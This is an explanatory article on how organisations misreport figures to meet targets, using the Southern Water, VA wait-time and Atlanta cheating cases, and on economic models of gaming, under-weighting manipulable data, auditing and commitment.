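# Misreporting in organisations: how auditing and tampering prevention change what decision-makers learn

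## What is misreporting to meet a target, and what can be done about it?

Misreporting to meet a target means reporting a false figure that others will use to reward or penalise you. It happens in companies, hospitals, schools and government agencies, wherever the people who produce a number also stand to gain from it. Those who rely on the number can check it, make it harder to falsify, punish people caught falsifying it, or trust it less.

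Southern Water, a sewerage company in the south of England, is a well-documented case. Every five years, Ofwat, the economic regulator of the water industry in England and Wales, reviews what companies may charge. A company that misses its agreed performance levels incurs penalties, which lower its customers' bills. Some of those levels concerned sewage treatment works. From 2009, companies took their own samples of treated wastewater and reported the results to the Environment Agency, the environmental regulator. If no wastewater was flowing when the sampler arrived, the Agency's guidance counted the missed sample as a pass, and the sampler did not have to return another day.

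Ofwat (2019) found that staff worked out when the samplers would come and made sure that nothing was flowing, either by taking wastewater to another works by tanker or by pumping it round again inside the same one. The company later reviewed 584 "no flow" events from 2010 to 2017 and judged that 99 were very likely staged and another 71 probably were. For 2015–16 it had reported that works complying with their permits served 100% of the population it covered, but the corrected figure was 97.41%. Even a small shortfall could bring a large penalty, because the scale ran from nothing at 99.9% to the annual maximum of £16.8 million at 99.8%.

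Ofwat based its decisions on the false figures. It applied no penalty for the share of failing works in 2010–15, although the corrected data would have led to penalties of about £58 million. The company also incurred no penalty for 2015–16. In total, it avoided £75 million in penalties, in 2017–18 prices, and customers paid higher bills than they should have.

Ofwat concluded that Southern Water had deliberately misreported. The courts have yet to decide whether individuals committed crimes. In July 2026 the Environment Agency's *EA commences criminal proceedings against Southern Water* announced a charge of conspiracy to defraud against four former employees, including a former chief executive. Reuters' *Former Southern Water CEO charged with fraud for ‘manipulating’ wastewater testing* (2026) included the company's response that it had uncovered the failures itself in 2017 and reported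 them to regulators. Ofwat's account adds that the company found the evidence while gathering emails the regulator had demanded.

### Goodhart, Strathern and Campbell

The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote in a 1975 article on monetary policy that an observed statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The best-known wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 article on audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The American psychologist Donald Campbell published his own version in 1976, having begun to formulate it by 1969. He argued that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt the indicator, and the more its use will distort the activity it should monitor.

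Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, separates Campbell's law from Goodhart's law, which people often treat as the same idea. Campbell was looking at people who exploit a metric, while Goodhart was looking at an inference that fails when the rules change. Goodhart's law doesn't require dishonesty. For example, a central bank may notice that two quantities move together and start to steer one of them. Banks and borrowers then adapt, and the old relationship disappears. Campbell's law covers cheating and also damage to the activity being measured. His own example was the school achievement test, which is a fair indicator under ordinary teaching but loses its value and distorts the teaching once scores become the goal.

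Strathern's sentence is the bluntest of the three and, read literally, too strong. Campbell treated the problem as a matter of degree. That matters to anyone who has to act on a number, because a figure that some people falsify some of the time may still be useful.

### Four ways a measure can fail

The simplest failure is a false report, in which someone observes one thing and writes down another. At a US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) clinic in southern Arizona, waiting time started on the date the patient wanted to be seen. Schedulers offered the next free appointment and then entered its date as the one the patient wanted, which made the recorded wait zero. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Alleged Wait-Time Manipulation* (2016) found zero-day waits in 76% of 5,802 routine appointments between December 2013 and August 2014.

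Bonuses do not seem to explain this. About 11% of the clinic physicians' performance pay depended on wait times in fiscal 2013, but none of it did in fiscal 2014, when staff made these entries. Managers still circulated each provider's figures, and one nurse said they told her to "fix it" if she fell short. Local training slides also taught the practice, so some schedulers may not have known that it broke national policy.

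A wrong figure does not prove that someone lied. At the VA's Phoenix hospital system, official data showed that 226 sampled patients waited an average of 24 days for their first primary care appointments. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Patient Wait Times, Scheduling Practices, and Alleged Patient Deaths* (2014) put the true average at 115 days and attributed most of the discrepancies to time that passed before staff created an appointment. By then the office had also opened a criminal investigation. The VA Office of Inspector General (2017) reported that searches of more than a million emails and other files had produced no finding of intentional manipulation.

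Real manipulation changes what people do, while a false report changes only what they write down. Manheim imagines a teacher who notices that students who ask questions learn more, and so awards marks for the number of questions asked. The count is accurate, but the lessons get worse. What Southern Water's staff did had elements of both, because they moved real sewage about and this produced a false compliance record.

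People can also distort results by selecting what gets measured. A student who takes easier courses will get higher grades. Every one of those grades is correct, but the choice of courses distorts the record.

Surrogation happens when managers come to treat a measure as if it were the goal behind it, with no intent to deceive. For example, a manager may start to think that the customer survey score is customer satisfaction. The accounting researchers Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and William Tayler, who coined the term, found in experiments that tying pay to a single measure makes the confusion worse. Researchers later found it even among managers whose pay did not depend on the measure.

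These failures call for different remedies. An auditor who compares reports with what patients asked for will find that the Arizona dates are false, but a similar check will find nothing wrong with the student's grades. The discussion from here on is mainly about false reports. It also covers real manipulation, because people may turn to it when lying gets harder, and selective measurement, because somebody has to choose a test before anyone can falsify its result.

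### The principal, the agent and the available tools

In economics, the principal is the person or body that uses a report to make a decision, and the agent is the one that produces the report and gains from a favourable decision. Ofwat was a principal and Southern Water its agent. There can also be layers of principals and agents within one organisation. Ofwat found that false information about the treatment works had circulated inside Southern Water as well as outside it.

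Tampering detection means checking reports after the agent has made them. Its strength, called the audit intensity, is the probability that an audit reveals the true result. Detection can start from statistics. After Georgia's 2009 school tests, the state had a contractor count how many wrong answers had been erased and replaced with right ones. Wilson, Bowers and Hyde report in *Georgia investigation into cheating in Atlanta Public Schools* that more than a fifth of classes had extreme counts in 52 of Atlanta's 90 schools, compared with 54 of about 1,800 schools elsewhere in the state. Investigators later found cheating in 44 of the 56 schools they examined.

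They reported in June 2011, two years after the tests, and by then people had acted on the scores. *Deal releases findings of Atlanta school probe* (Office of Governor Nathan Deal, 2011) quotes the governor on the harm to pupils who move up without mastering the material, and to parents who "lose sight of their child's true progress".

Tampering prevention makes a false report difficult or impossible to produce. The Environment Agency requires water companies to keep their sampling teams separate from their operating teams and to take samples unannounced. That secrecy broke down at Southern Water, where lists of upcoming sample dates circulated among staff. A newer rule, which is harder to get around, requires the company to reschedule the sample if nothing is flowing. Ofwat noted in 2019 that a second sampling programme, under a European directive, already worked that way. The Agency has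 also tightened detection. Its staff now shadow the companies' samplers, and in 2026 it began taking its own samples as a cross-check.

Organisations caught misreporting can be fined. Ofwat judged a penalty of £37.7 million appropriate for Southern Water, or 6.7% of the turnover of its wholesale wastewater business, then reduced it to £3 million in exchange for rebates to customers. An agent will consider the chance of detection as well as the size of the fine, so a heavy fine with few audits behind it may deter very little.

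The principal can also give the number less weight, as the VA did when it took waiting times out of physicians' pay. This weakens the motive to falsify, but it also makes an honest figure less useful.

The last tool is the choice of who designs the test, who carries it out and who reports the result. The Environment Agency took the wastewater samples itself until 2009, when the companies took over the job. The British government has now committed to ending self-monitoring. In *Organizing Data Analytics*, Alonso and Câmara (2024) model an organisation whose three tools are prevention, detection and the choice of who designs the test.

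The effect of an announced rule depends largely on whether agents believe the principal will follow it. Commitment is her ability to fix a rule in advance and keep to it when she would later prefer another. Suppose a regulator promises to audit one report in five, at £10,000 each. If the promise makes every report honest, the audits will find nothing, and she would rather save the money by skipping them. Agents can foresee this, so the promise alone will not keep them honest. She needs something that binds her, perhaps a statute or a separate audit office with its own budget.

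Ofwat's penalty scale was a commitment in this sense. Ofwat agreed the scale with Southern Water in the 2014 price review, and it set the penalty for each tenth of a percentage point until 2020. Ofwat could still question the company's data. In December 2017 it warned Southern Water that it expected to revise the company's 2010–15 settlement if the earlier information proved inaccurate.

### How much a pass should change the principal's mind

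A principal who cannot commit in advance to a response does whatever looks best once the report has arrived. That depends on how far the report should change her beliefs, which she can calculate using Bayes' rule.

Take a regulator who must decide whether to renew the permits of 100 treatment plants. She knows from experience that 60 are sound and 40 are failing, but not which are which. Every sound plant passes the test. A failing plant passes with some probability, the false-pass rate. For a plant that has passed, Bayes' rule reads:

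P(sound, given a pass) = P(sound) × P(pass, given sound) ÷ P(pass)

With a false-pass rate of 10%, all 60 sound plants pass and so do 4 of the 40 failing ones. Since 60 of the 64 plants that pass are sound, a pass raises the regulator's belief that a plant is sound from 60% to about 94%. Suppose she gains 1 unit from renewing a sound plant's permit, loses 4 from renewing a failing plant's, and gets 0 from refusing. She should then renew only when she is at least 80% sure that the plant is sound.

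| False-pass rate | Plants that pass | Failing plants among them | Belief after a pass | Regulator's best total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64 | 4 | 94% | 44 |
| 20% | 68 | 8 | 88% | 28 |
| 50% | 80 | 20 | 75% | 0 |
| 100% | 100 | 40 | 60% | 0 |

At a false-pass rate of 50%, a pass still raises her belief from 60% to 75%, but that isn't enough to change her decision, so she refuses every plant, including those that passed. She doesn't need to commit to this in advance, because refusing is what she prefers when her belief is only 75%. Alonso and Câmara build their theory on this kind of justified doubt, which they call "credible skepticism".

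One test is more informative than another if it would let the principal decide at least as well whatever she stands to gain or lose, and better for some stakes. The 10% test is more informative than the 50% test. For example, if a mistaken renewal lost her only 2 units, the totals would be 52 with the 10% test and 20 with the 50% test. More generally, anyone who has the 10% test's results can reproduce the 50% test's by adding false passes, but nobody can recover the 10% test's results from the 50% test's. The 10% test gives a fail to 36 failing plants. If someone changed 16 of those fails to passes at random, 20 failing plants would pass, as they do under the 50% test.

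If the test stays the same, this kind of tampering can only reduce the principal's information. But the rules for checking reports may change which test the agent uses, so less manipulation doesn't always mean better information. Suppose that under lax checks the agent uses the 10% test and staff falsify 4 of the 36 fails. The false-pass rate rises to 20%, and the regulator's total is 28. Under strict checks nobody falsifies anything, but the agent uses the 50% test, and the regulator's total is 0. A regulator who counted only false reports would choose the strict checks and end up worse off. In the model in *Organizing Data Analytics*, preventing manipulation and getting good information often conflict in this way, and the principal forgoes perfect detection or prevention to get informative tests.

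## When does manipulation destroy information, and how much should the number then count?

The principal loses no information to manipulation if every agent inflates a figure by the same amount and she knows that amount, because she can subtract it. Suppose every company in an industry overstates its profits by £10 million. An investor who knows this will read a reported £110 million as £100 million and value the company correctly.

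Companies go on inflating their earnings even when they fool nobody, because investors expect it and would read an honest report of £100 million as £90 million. A company that stopped would look worse than it is. The economist Jeremy Stein modelled this problem, known as signal jamming, in 1989. In his model, as Gamba and Hennessy describe it in *Manipulable Data, Goodhart's Law, and Credit Risk Prediction*, managers borrow in secret, at a cost, to raise their companies' earnings. Investors work out how much inflation is worth the managers' while and still price the shares correctly, so they lose no information, although the borrowing wastes money.

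### When subtraction fails

Subtracting the average inflation doesn't recover each agent's true figure when agents inflate by different amounts and the principal can't tell how much each one adds. Suppose half the companies add £20 million and the other half add nothing. A company that reports £110 million may then have a true figure of £110 million or £90 million. An investor who subtracts the average of £10 million will estimate the average across companies correctly but will be off by £10 million for each company.

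Such differences can come from incentives that outsiders can't see. A manager who is about to sell shares gains more from a high price than one who plans to keep them. In *Reporting Bias* (2000), Paul Fischer and Robert Verrecchia modelled hidden incentives of this kind and found that reports become less informative as managers have more to gain. Ball extends this result to several measures at once in *Scoring Strategic Agents* (2019).

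Agents also differ in skill and scruples. In *Muddled Information*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) distinguish an agent's natural action, or what he would do if nobody judged him by it, from his gaming ability, or how easily he can push the number up. A high figure may reflect either one. As the stakes rise, the figure reveals more about gaming ability and less about the natural action. Showing the same figure to more people can therefore make it less useful to those who already had it. For example, if landlords and employers start using credit scores, borrowers have more reason to game them, and banks may learn less from them.

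Information can also disappear at the top of a scale, even if all agents are equally good at inflating their scores. Suppose every treatment plant adds 10 points to an inspection score that can't exceed 100. The regulator can subtract 10 from a reported 75, but all the plants with true scores from 90 to 100 will report 100, and she can't tell them apart.

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) showed that some bunching of this kind is hard to avoid. In its model, bigger lies hurt the agent more, whether through penalties after random audits, the effort of falsifying records or a dislike of lying. Almost every agent exaggerates. The principal allows for this and can still work out the true position of agents low on the scale, but those near the top run out of room to exaggerate and send the same reports. When lying hurts agents more, the bunch shrinks but doesn't disappear.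 If the scale has no upper limit, reports can reveal everything even when lying hurts agents very little.

The VA clinic in southern Arizona recorded waits of zero days, the best possible value, for patients who had waited different lengths of time. No correction to those zeros could have shown which patients had waited longest.

### A model of a number that people can inflate

If a principal can't undo the manipulation, she can still choose how strongly to respond to the number. Frankel and Kartik (2021), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, work out the best response in a model with two equations:

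x = η + mβγ

y = βx + β₀

One of their examples is a shopping website that ranks sellers by their customer reviews. The principal runs the website and the sellers are the agents. The letters then have these meanings:

- x is the average rating that the principal sees.
- η (eta) is the rating the seller would have from genuine buyers alone, and is what she wants to know.
- γ (gamma) is the seller's gaming ability, which here includes his willingness to pay for fake reviews.
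- m is the manipulability of the rating, or how easily sellers in general can inflate it. It can also stand for how much they all have at stake.
- y is her decision, in this case how prominently the website shows the seller.
- β (beta) is the weight she gives the rating, and β₀ is a constant that she can set as she likes.

The term mβγ is the amount by which a seller inflates his rating. Each extra point of inflation raises his prominence by β. Frankel and Kartik assume that the cost of inflation rises with its square, so each extra point costs more than the one before. They also assume that inflation costs less for sellers with high γ and when m is high. A seller inflates until the next point would cost as much as it brings in, which happens at mβγ. If the principal ignored ratings (β = 0), nobody would buy fake reviews.

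She wants y to match η, and her loss is the square of the gap, (y − η)². Frankel and Kartik split the average loss into two parts. Information loss is the error that would remain if she made the best use of the ratings. Misallocation loss is the extra error from using the ratings in some other way.

Take a simple case. Let m = 1, and suppose that γ varies across sellers as much as η does and that the two are uncorrelated. Measure both as distances from their averages. This does no harm, because the principal can use β₀ to remove average inflation, just as the investors subtracted their £10 million. The gap between her decision and the truth is then:

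y − η = β²γ − (1 − β)η

Squaring this, averaging over all sellers and dividing by the variance of η gives:

Loss = (1 − β)² + β⁴

Her loss would be 1 if she ignored the ratings and treated every seller as average. The term (1 − β)² is the loss from playing down real differences between sellers. The term β⁴ is the loss from letting fake reviews influence the ranking. It grows quickly because a higher weight leads sellers to buy more fake reviews and also makes each fake review move the ranking further.

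| Weight β | How the principal arrives at it | Information loss | Misallocation loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | She ignores the ratings | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.59 | She commits to the best weight | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| 0.68 | She re-estimates until the weight settles | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 1 | She trusts the old data | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Before the website used ratings to rank sellers, nobody had a reason to fake them, so ratings in the old data match genuine quality exactly. A principal who relies on those data will take each rating at face value, giving it the naive weight of 1. Sellers then respond by faking ratings, and the result is as bad as if she had ignored them.

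She will probably notice and estimate the relationship again. In this case, the best weight for data produced under a weight β is 1 ÷ (1 + β²). For ratings collected while β was 1, the best weight is only 0.5. Sellers fake less at 0.5, so the best weight for the next set of data rises to 0.8. The next two estimates are 0.61 and 0.73, and the weight eventually settles at about 0.68, where estimating it again gives the same value. The loss falls to 0.32, all of it information loss.

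### Why the best rule under-uses the data

The principal can do better by setting β below the self-consistent weight of 0.68. At that weight she is making the best use of the ratings, so a small cut in β causes hardly any misallocation. But it also makes sellers fake less, which improves the ratings straight away. Further cuts help her until β reaches about 0.59. By then, information loss has fallen by 0.06 and misallocation has added 0.03 to her loss.

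Frankel and Kartik proved that, in their model, the best weight on the number is always above zero and below every positive self-consistent weight, including when gaming ability and quality are correlated.

The principal can keep the weight at 0.59 only if she commits to it. Once sellers have responded to that weight, their ratings are informative enough to justify 0.74, so a principal who is free to change her mind will want to raise it. Sellers who expect this will buy more fake reviews from the start, and the weight will end up at 0.68 again.

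The treatment works inspection is a starker example under a second model, which Frankel and Kartik present in an appendix. Suppose again that 60 of 100 works are sound and 40 are failing. Sound works always pass, but a failing one can fake a pass. The regulator now grades each works, and she wants to give sound works 1 and failing works 0. A failing works gains from faking only if a pass raises its grade by more than 0.3.

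If she gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, every failing works will fake a pass, and her average squared error will be 0.40. If she lowers the grade for a pass to 0.6, the true share of sound works, faking is still worthwhile, and the error is 0.24. If she instead commits to 0.72 for a pass and 0.42 for a fail, the difference of 0.3 is too small to make faking worthwhile. All the results are then honest and her error drops to about 0.12, although the grades look far too cautious. Once she sees honest results, she would want to switch back to 1 and 0, so the scheme succeeds only if she is unable to change the grades.

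In this example, information is lost because all the works end up with the top result, as in Kartik's model, and not because of hidden differences in their ability to game the number. The case for under-weighting therefore doesn't depend on one particular cause of the loss.

A principal in a competitive market may be unable to commit to underweighting data. A bank that gave credit data less weight than they deserved would lose out to banks that used them fully, and the same may be true of a college that played down test scores. Frankel and Kartik suggest that such markets will tend to settle at the self-consistent weight, and that regulation might improve accuracy. A dominant website is better able to commit, because sellers respond to its policy in particular.

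### What prevention adds

Prevention lowers m. The website could, for instance, accept reviews only from confirmed buyers. With the other assumptions unchanged, the loss becomes (1 − β)² + m²β⁴, and the results are:

| Manipulability m | Self-consistent weight | Loss at that weight | Best weight with commitment | Loss at that weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.77 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.59 | 0.29 |
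| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.46 |

Prevention helps at every level and lets the principal put more weight on the number. In these examples, prevention reduces the loss much more than commitment does. Halving m from 1 to 0.5 cuts the loss by more than half even if she can't commit, while commitment at m = 1 cuts it by less than a tenth.

The loss also falls when gaming ability varies less between agents. The average level of gaming ability makes no difference, because the constant removes it. School tests are another of Frankel and Kartik's examples. If only some applicants can afford coaching, free coaching for everyone could increase the total amount of gaming and still make the scores more informative, provided that it narrowed the differences in gaming ability.

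Prevention is this reliable only because η stays the same whatever the principal does. For example, a seller has a genuine rating, and fewer fake reviews make it easier to see. In the earlier example of the 10% and 50% tests, staff responded to strict checks by choosing a less informative test, but nobody in this model responds to stricter rules that way.

### Several measures and the case for hiding them

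Most principals have more than one measure. A lender may see how long a borrower has had credit and how much of the available credit the borrower is using. The second is easier to change, for example by spreading spending across several cards. In Ball's model, it is broadly right to shift weight towards the measure that is harder to game. If two measures would be equally accurate without manipulation, the principal should give less weight to the one that people differ more in their ability to distort.

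Ball also found that a lender may do better with less information. Suppose a scoring company sees all the measures and gives the lender only a total, roughly as FICO does with the credit scores many American lenders use. The company can discourage gaming by giving the easily gamed measure less weight than the data justify. A lender who could see that measure separately would be tempted to put the weight back. She can't if she sees only the total, so hiding the separate measures partly substitutes for a commitment to keep the weight low.

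The lender must still be willing to follow the score. If the company under-weighted every measure, she would notice that the scores varied too little and scale them back up. So when the company under-weights one measure, it has to over-weight another, which keeps the score right on average. This works only with at least two measures. If there is only one, and the score rises in a straight line with it, the lender can calculate the measure from the score.

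The gains can be tiny. In Ball's main example there are two measures, equally accurate if nobody games them, but the ability to distort the second varies twice as much between borrowers. Solving the example numerically gives these expected errors, as shares of the error the lender would make with no data at all:

| What the lender can do | Weight on first measure | Weight on second measure | Expected error |
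|---|---|---|---|
| Sees both measures, cannot commit | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.377 |
| Sees only the best score | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.376 |
| Sees both measures and commits to a rule | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.375 |

Without manipulation the error would be 0.333, so even full commitment recovers only about a twentieth of the accuracy lost to manipulation. Ball's ranking of the three arrangements holds generally, but a lender would need to know how large the gain is before giving up data to get it.

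The effect of prevention is also less certain when there are several measures. Ball gives an example in which a lender sees all the measures and can't commit, and more variation in the ability to distort does not make her worse off. Reducing the variation therefore won't always help her. But if she receives only the best score, less variation never hurts her.

### A field experiment in Kenya

These models assume that people differ in gaming ability, and that a principal can estimate how they will respond to a rule. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, tested both assumptions with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. Lenders in Kenya often use applicants' phone activity to decide on small loans, and some borrowers have learned to manipulate the data. The researchers could not legally make loans, so they built an app that recorded phone use and paid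 people based on its predictions about them.

In some weeks of the experiment, participants received a payment whatever they did, so the researchers could observe their normal behaviour. In others, the app paid them for one randomly chosen activity, such as 12 Kenyan shillings for each incoming call. The researchers used the changes in behaviour to estimate how hard each activity was to manipulate. Finally, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings to participants whose phone use looked like that of, for example, a high earner. The researchers randomly varied whether these payments followed a standard prediction rule or one that accounted for manipulation, and whether participants saw the formula, which came with a calculator for trying out different behaviour.

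People differed in how easily they could change their behaviour. Those who described themselves as good with technology found it easier, but much of the variation had no visible explanation, and a principal can't adjust for differences of that kind.

The cost of manipulation also differed by activity. In their online appendix, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) estimate that manipulating the number of outgoing calls cost about 14 times as much as manipulating the number of outgoing texts. The standard rule for predicting income subtracted about half a shilling for each text a person sent and added 0.66 shillings for each call. The robust rule subtracted only 0.10 for each text and added 0.53 for each call. It cut the weight on texts by about 80% and the weight on calls by about 20%, the pattern the theory recommends.

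The robust rules produced more accurate decisions on average. When participants could see the formula, performance fell by 23% under the standard rules (standard error 5.9 percentage points) and by 9.3% under the robust rules (standard error 4.2 points). Allowing for manipulation therefore removed about 59% of the loss from showing participants the formula, although that estimate has a large standard error of 18.7 points.

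This is good evidence that a principal can measure manipulation in advance and design around it, but weaker evidence about what would happen over several years. Each challenge lasted a week, whereas a real borrower has months to learn and may share what works with others. The participants also changed their actual phone use, so the experiment tested real manipulation and is less informative about false reports.

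The method needs data on how people respond, which the researchers gathered by running randomised trials for weeks. They also tried a cheaper way, asking people how they would respond. For income, their model predicted a typical error under an open formula of $3.88 with the standard rule, $3.64 with a rule based on the survey answers and $3.59 with the rule based on the experiment. If these predictions are right, the survey would achieve most of the reduction in error.

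Many organisations do none of this and just retrain their prediction rules when performance drops. In the simple model of website ratings, repeated retraining settled at 0.68. Björkegren and colleagues simulated a case with three kinds of behaviour in which retraining never settles. The rule swings between heavy and light use of the most easily gamed behaviour, and people adapt each time. After the first retraining, the rule had a squared error of 1.9 on the data used to fit it and 1,491 once people responded. The robust rule had an error of about 7 in both situations. The researchers chose the numbers to show how large the error can get, so the size of the difference is not typical, but it shows why a good fit to past data is poor evidence that a rule will predict well once it is in use.

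### When the principal should not give the number less weight

The argument for under-weighting assumes that gaming ability is useless to the principal, but sometimes it is valuable. An employee who can raise his output when it matters may be well suited to an important job, and a student who is good at preparing for tests may do well in later courses. Frankel and Kartik therefore let the principal care about a mixture of the natural action and gaming ability. If m = 1, the two are uncorrelated, and gaming ability makes up more than about 38% of the mixture, she should instead commit to a weight higher than the self-consistent one. Stronger incentives reveal more about who can respond to them.

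A similar reversal can occur if the principal benefits directly from a higher x. A school that wants its pupils to study may accept less informative scores in return for more effort. But a government that cares about the time citizens waste on gaming a benefit rule has an extra reason to reduce the weight.

The best weight also depends on how gaming relates to quality. If sellers who buy fake reviews also sell worse products, a little manipulation narrows the spread of ratings, because the worst sellers inflate theirs the most. The best weight can then be above 1, to widen the spread again. It is still below the self-consistent weight, so the principal under-uses the data even though she appears to exaggerate them.

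Frankel and Kartik consider only linear rules, in which each one-point change in the number changes the decision by the same amount. These rules are easy to explain and to commit to, but a more complicated rule might do better. Economists have also studied tests whose inputs agents can falsify. In that work, the designer can change the test as well as the response to it.

How people can manipulate a number also matters. In the main model, an agent can inflate it a little or a lot. Gamba and Hennessy studied borrowers who can only raise a number by a fixed amount or leave it alone. If the number is a weak guide to repayment, the lender should give it less weight, so that few borrowers manipulate it. If it is a strong guide, she may do best to give it more weight than the original data justify. Almost every borrower will then manipulate it by the same amount, so she can subtract the inflation,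 as Stein's investors did.

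## How much auditing does it take to make reports truthful?

If a principal checks reports often enough that people don't gain by lying, she may not have to give the reported numbers less weight.

Suppose a false report gains the agent g if nobody finds out. If an audit exposes it, he loses that gain and also pays a penalty F. With an audit probability of p, he has a chance of 1 − p of gaining g and a chance of p of losing F. Lying doesn't pay on average if:

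p ≥ g ÷ (g + F)

If g is £10,000 and F is £40,000, the principal needs an audit probability of 20%. An agent who misreports then has an 80% chance of gaining £10,000 and a 20% chance of losing £40,000, so the expected gain is zero. A penalty of £90,000 would reduce the required probability to 10%. With no penalty, the principal would have to audit every report.

Southern Water's scheme would have been unprofitable only if the chance of detection exceeded about two-thirds, assuming the company expected, if caught, to repay the £75 million it avoided and pay the £37.7 million fine that Ofwat judged appropriate. This estimate leaves out criminal charges and damage to the company's reputation, which also deter misreporting.

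The formula assumes that every audit reveals the truth. If audits expose only half of all lies, the principal in the first example has to audit 40% of reports.

The law may cap penalties for misreporting, and nobody can lose more than they have. *Dynamic contracting under soft information* (Roger, 2019) models a chief executive who has no wealth to seize and who reports results that shareholders can't see. The worst they can do is dismiss him without pay, which deters misreporting only while he still has future pay to lose. The best contract therefore never lets his expected pay fall below a floor. If poor results bring it down to the floor, the company dismisses him with a payoff.

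### Which reports to audit

Economists call this problem costly state verification. In *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, Townsend (1979) modelled a firm that raises money from an outside investor. The investor can't see what the firm's project earns unless the firm pays for an audit. Before the project starts, the two agree on what the firm will pay the investor and in which cases there will be an audit. Townsend assumed that audits are exact and that both sides keep to the contract.

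Without an audit, the firm must pay the same amount whatever it earns, because otherwise it would report whichever figure led to the smallest payment. It can pay less only if it submits to an audit. Townsend proved that, under the best contract of this kind, audits take place only when earnings fall below a cutoff. This resembles ordinary debt, in which a borrower pays a fixed sum or goes through bankruptcy. It also resembles insurance with an excess, where people claim only for large losses and the insurer checks only the claims.

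Honest reporting doesn't require auditing every report of low earnings. Townsend himself showed this with an example in which a project either succeeds or fails. A successful firm that reported failure would lose everything if audited, so an audit probability somewhat below 100% still deters it from lying and saves money. With the earlier figures, if 100 people report low earnings and each audit costs £2,000, auditing all of them costs £200,000. Auditing a random 20% costs £40,000 and removes the incentive to lie just as well.

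In later models of taxation and insurance, the best policy also uses random audits, and it rewards people whom an audit finds honest. For example, a tax authority could collect an extra £2,000 from everyone who reports a low income. Someone who lied successfully would then gain £8,000 instead of £10,000, and the necessary audit rate would fall from one in five to one in six. If the authority gave £12,000 to each honest person it audited, the reward would offset the extra charge, and people with low incomes would lose nothing on average.

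Audits should focus on the reports that liars would send. *Income tax compliance in a principal-agent framework* (1985) compared auditing everyone who reports an income below a cutoff with auditing people at random, regardless of the income they report. The cutoff policy was always at least as good, because random audits waste effort on people who report high incomes and have little to gain from lying.

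When high reports bring rewards, the principal should audit high reports instead. In Brzustowski and Erlanson (2024), *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity*, each agent wants the largest possible share of a good, and the principal can audit only some agents. Those who report above a cutoff enter a pool for random audits. In Roger's model, the chief executive also gains by overstating his results, so the audit intensity has to rise with the results he reports.

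### When the principal cannot commit

Once reports are honest, the principal would rather skip the audits these policies require, as would the regulator who promised to check one report in five. Pollrich (2017), in *Mediated audits*, adds that outsiders can't easily hold her to a random policy because it is hard to tell whether she followed it.

Economists study auditing without commitment as an inspection game. The agent decides whether to lie and the regulator decides whether to audit, and neither sees the other's choice first. The agent can still gain £10,000 or lose £40,000. An audit costs the regulator £2,000, and a lie that she misses costs her £20,000. Each cell shows the agent's result and then the regulator's:

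| | Regulator audits | Regulator doesn't audit |
|---|---|---|
| Agent lies | −£40,000, −£2,000 | +£10,000, −£20,000 |
| Agent is honest | £0, −£2,000 | £0, £0 |

If the agent were always honest, the regulator would stop auditing. He would then start to lie, she would audit again, and he would go back to being honest. In the only equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing strategy, both choose at random. She audits 20% of the time, so he neither gains nor loses by lying on average. He lies 10% of the time, so an audit saves her £2,000 on average, exactly what it costs. Some lying has to remain because if he lied less often, she would stop auditing and he would gain by lying again.

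The same reasoning applies to the 100 treatment plants, of which 60 are sound and 40 are failing. Suppose each plant's operator reports on its condition and the regulator audits only favourable reports. She gains £5,000 from renewing a sound plant's permit and loses £20,000 from renewing a failing one's, the same ratio as before. She will audit some favourable reports and skip others only if 10% of them are false. This happens when the operators of, on average, about 6.7 of the 40 failing plants report them as sound.

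A favourable report that she hasn't audited is therefore 90% likely to be true. She needs to be only 80% sure to renew a permit, so she accepts it. In general, the probability that such a report is true is:

1 − (cost of an audit ÷ cost of a missed lie)

The penalty doesn't appear in this formula. A higher one means that she can audit less often, but it doesn't make the reports any more reliable:

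| Penalty | Cost of an audit | Favourable reports audited | False reports | False reports missed | Chance that an unaudited favourable report is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| £40,000 | £2,000 | 20% | 6.7 | 5.3 | 90% |
| £90,000 | £2,000 | 10% | 6.7 | 6.0 | 90% |
| £40,000 | £1,000 | 20% | 3.2 | 2.5 | 95% |

More than doubling the penalty lets more false reports through, because the number of lies stays the same and the regulator catches fewer of them. Cheaper audits make the reports more reliable. Letting her keep the fines would also make them more reliable, because she would gain more from each lie she caught. With a £40,000 fine and £2,000 audits, only 3.3% of favourable reports would be false.

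In this example, a regulator who could commit to a 20% audit rate would receive 60 favourable reports, all true, and audit 12 of them. She would end up with £276,000, compared with about £167,000 without commitment. Di Porto and co-authors fitted a strategic auditing game to Italian tax data and used it to calculate how much the tax authorities lose by being unable to commit.

A government may be able to recover this loss by delegating audit policy to a manager. Mookherjee (1989), in *Delegation as Commitment*, showed that the government can do as well as it would under full commitment if it pays the manager according to publicly observable totals. Committing directly to those same totals would not achieve this. The solution depends on the manager responding to her pay as intended, and auditors may have aims of their own.

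### Thresholds and limited places

Computer scientists have studied how to divide audits among many applicants. This work is part of strategic classification, the study of automated decision rules for cases where people change their data to get a better result.

In *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification*, Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik (2020) considered agencies that score applicants partly on what they report about themselves, for instance to allocate housing to homeless people. The agency announces its scoring formula and audit policy, and can audit only a limited number of applicants. Anyone it catches lying loses the benefit and pays a fine. The researchers looked for the audit policy that minimises the largest gain any applicant could expect from lying while everyone else tells the truth.

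A proof shows that if everyone who scores above a threshold receives the same benefit, the agency should audit all suspicious reports at the same rate. A report is suspicious if it puts the applicant above the threshold but the truth might put him below it. All successful lies earn the same benefit, so if the agency audited some suspicious reports less often than others, liars would submit those.

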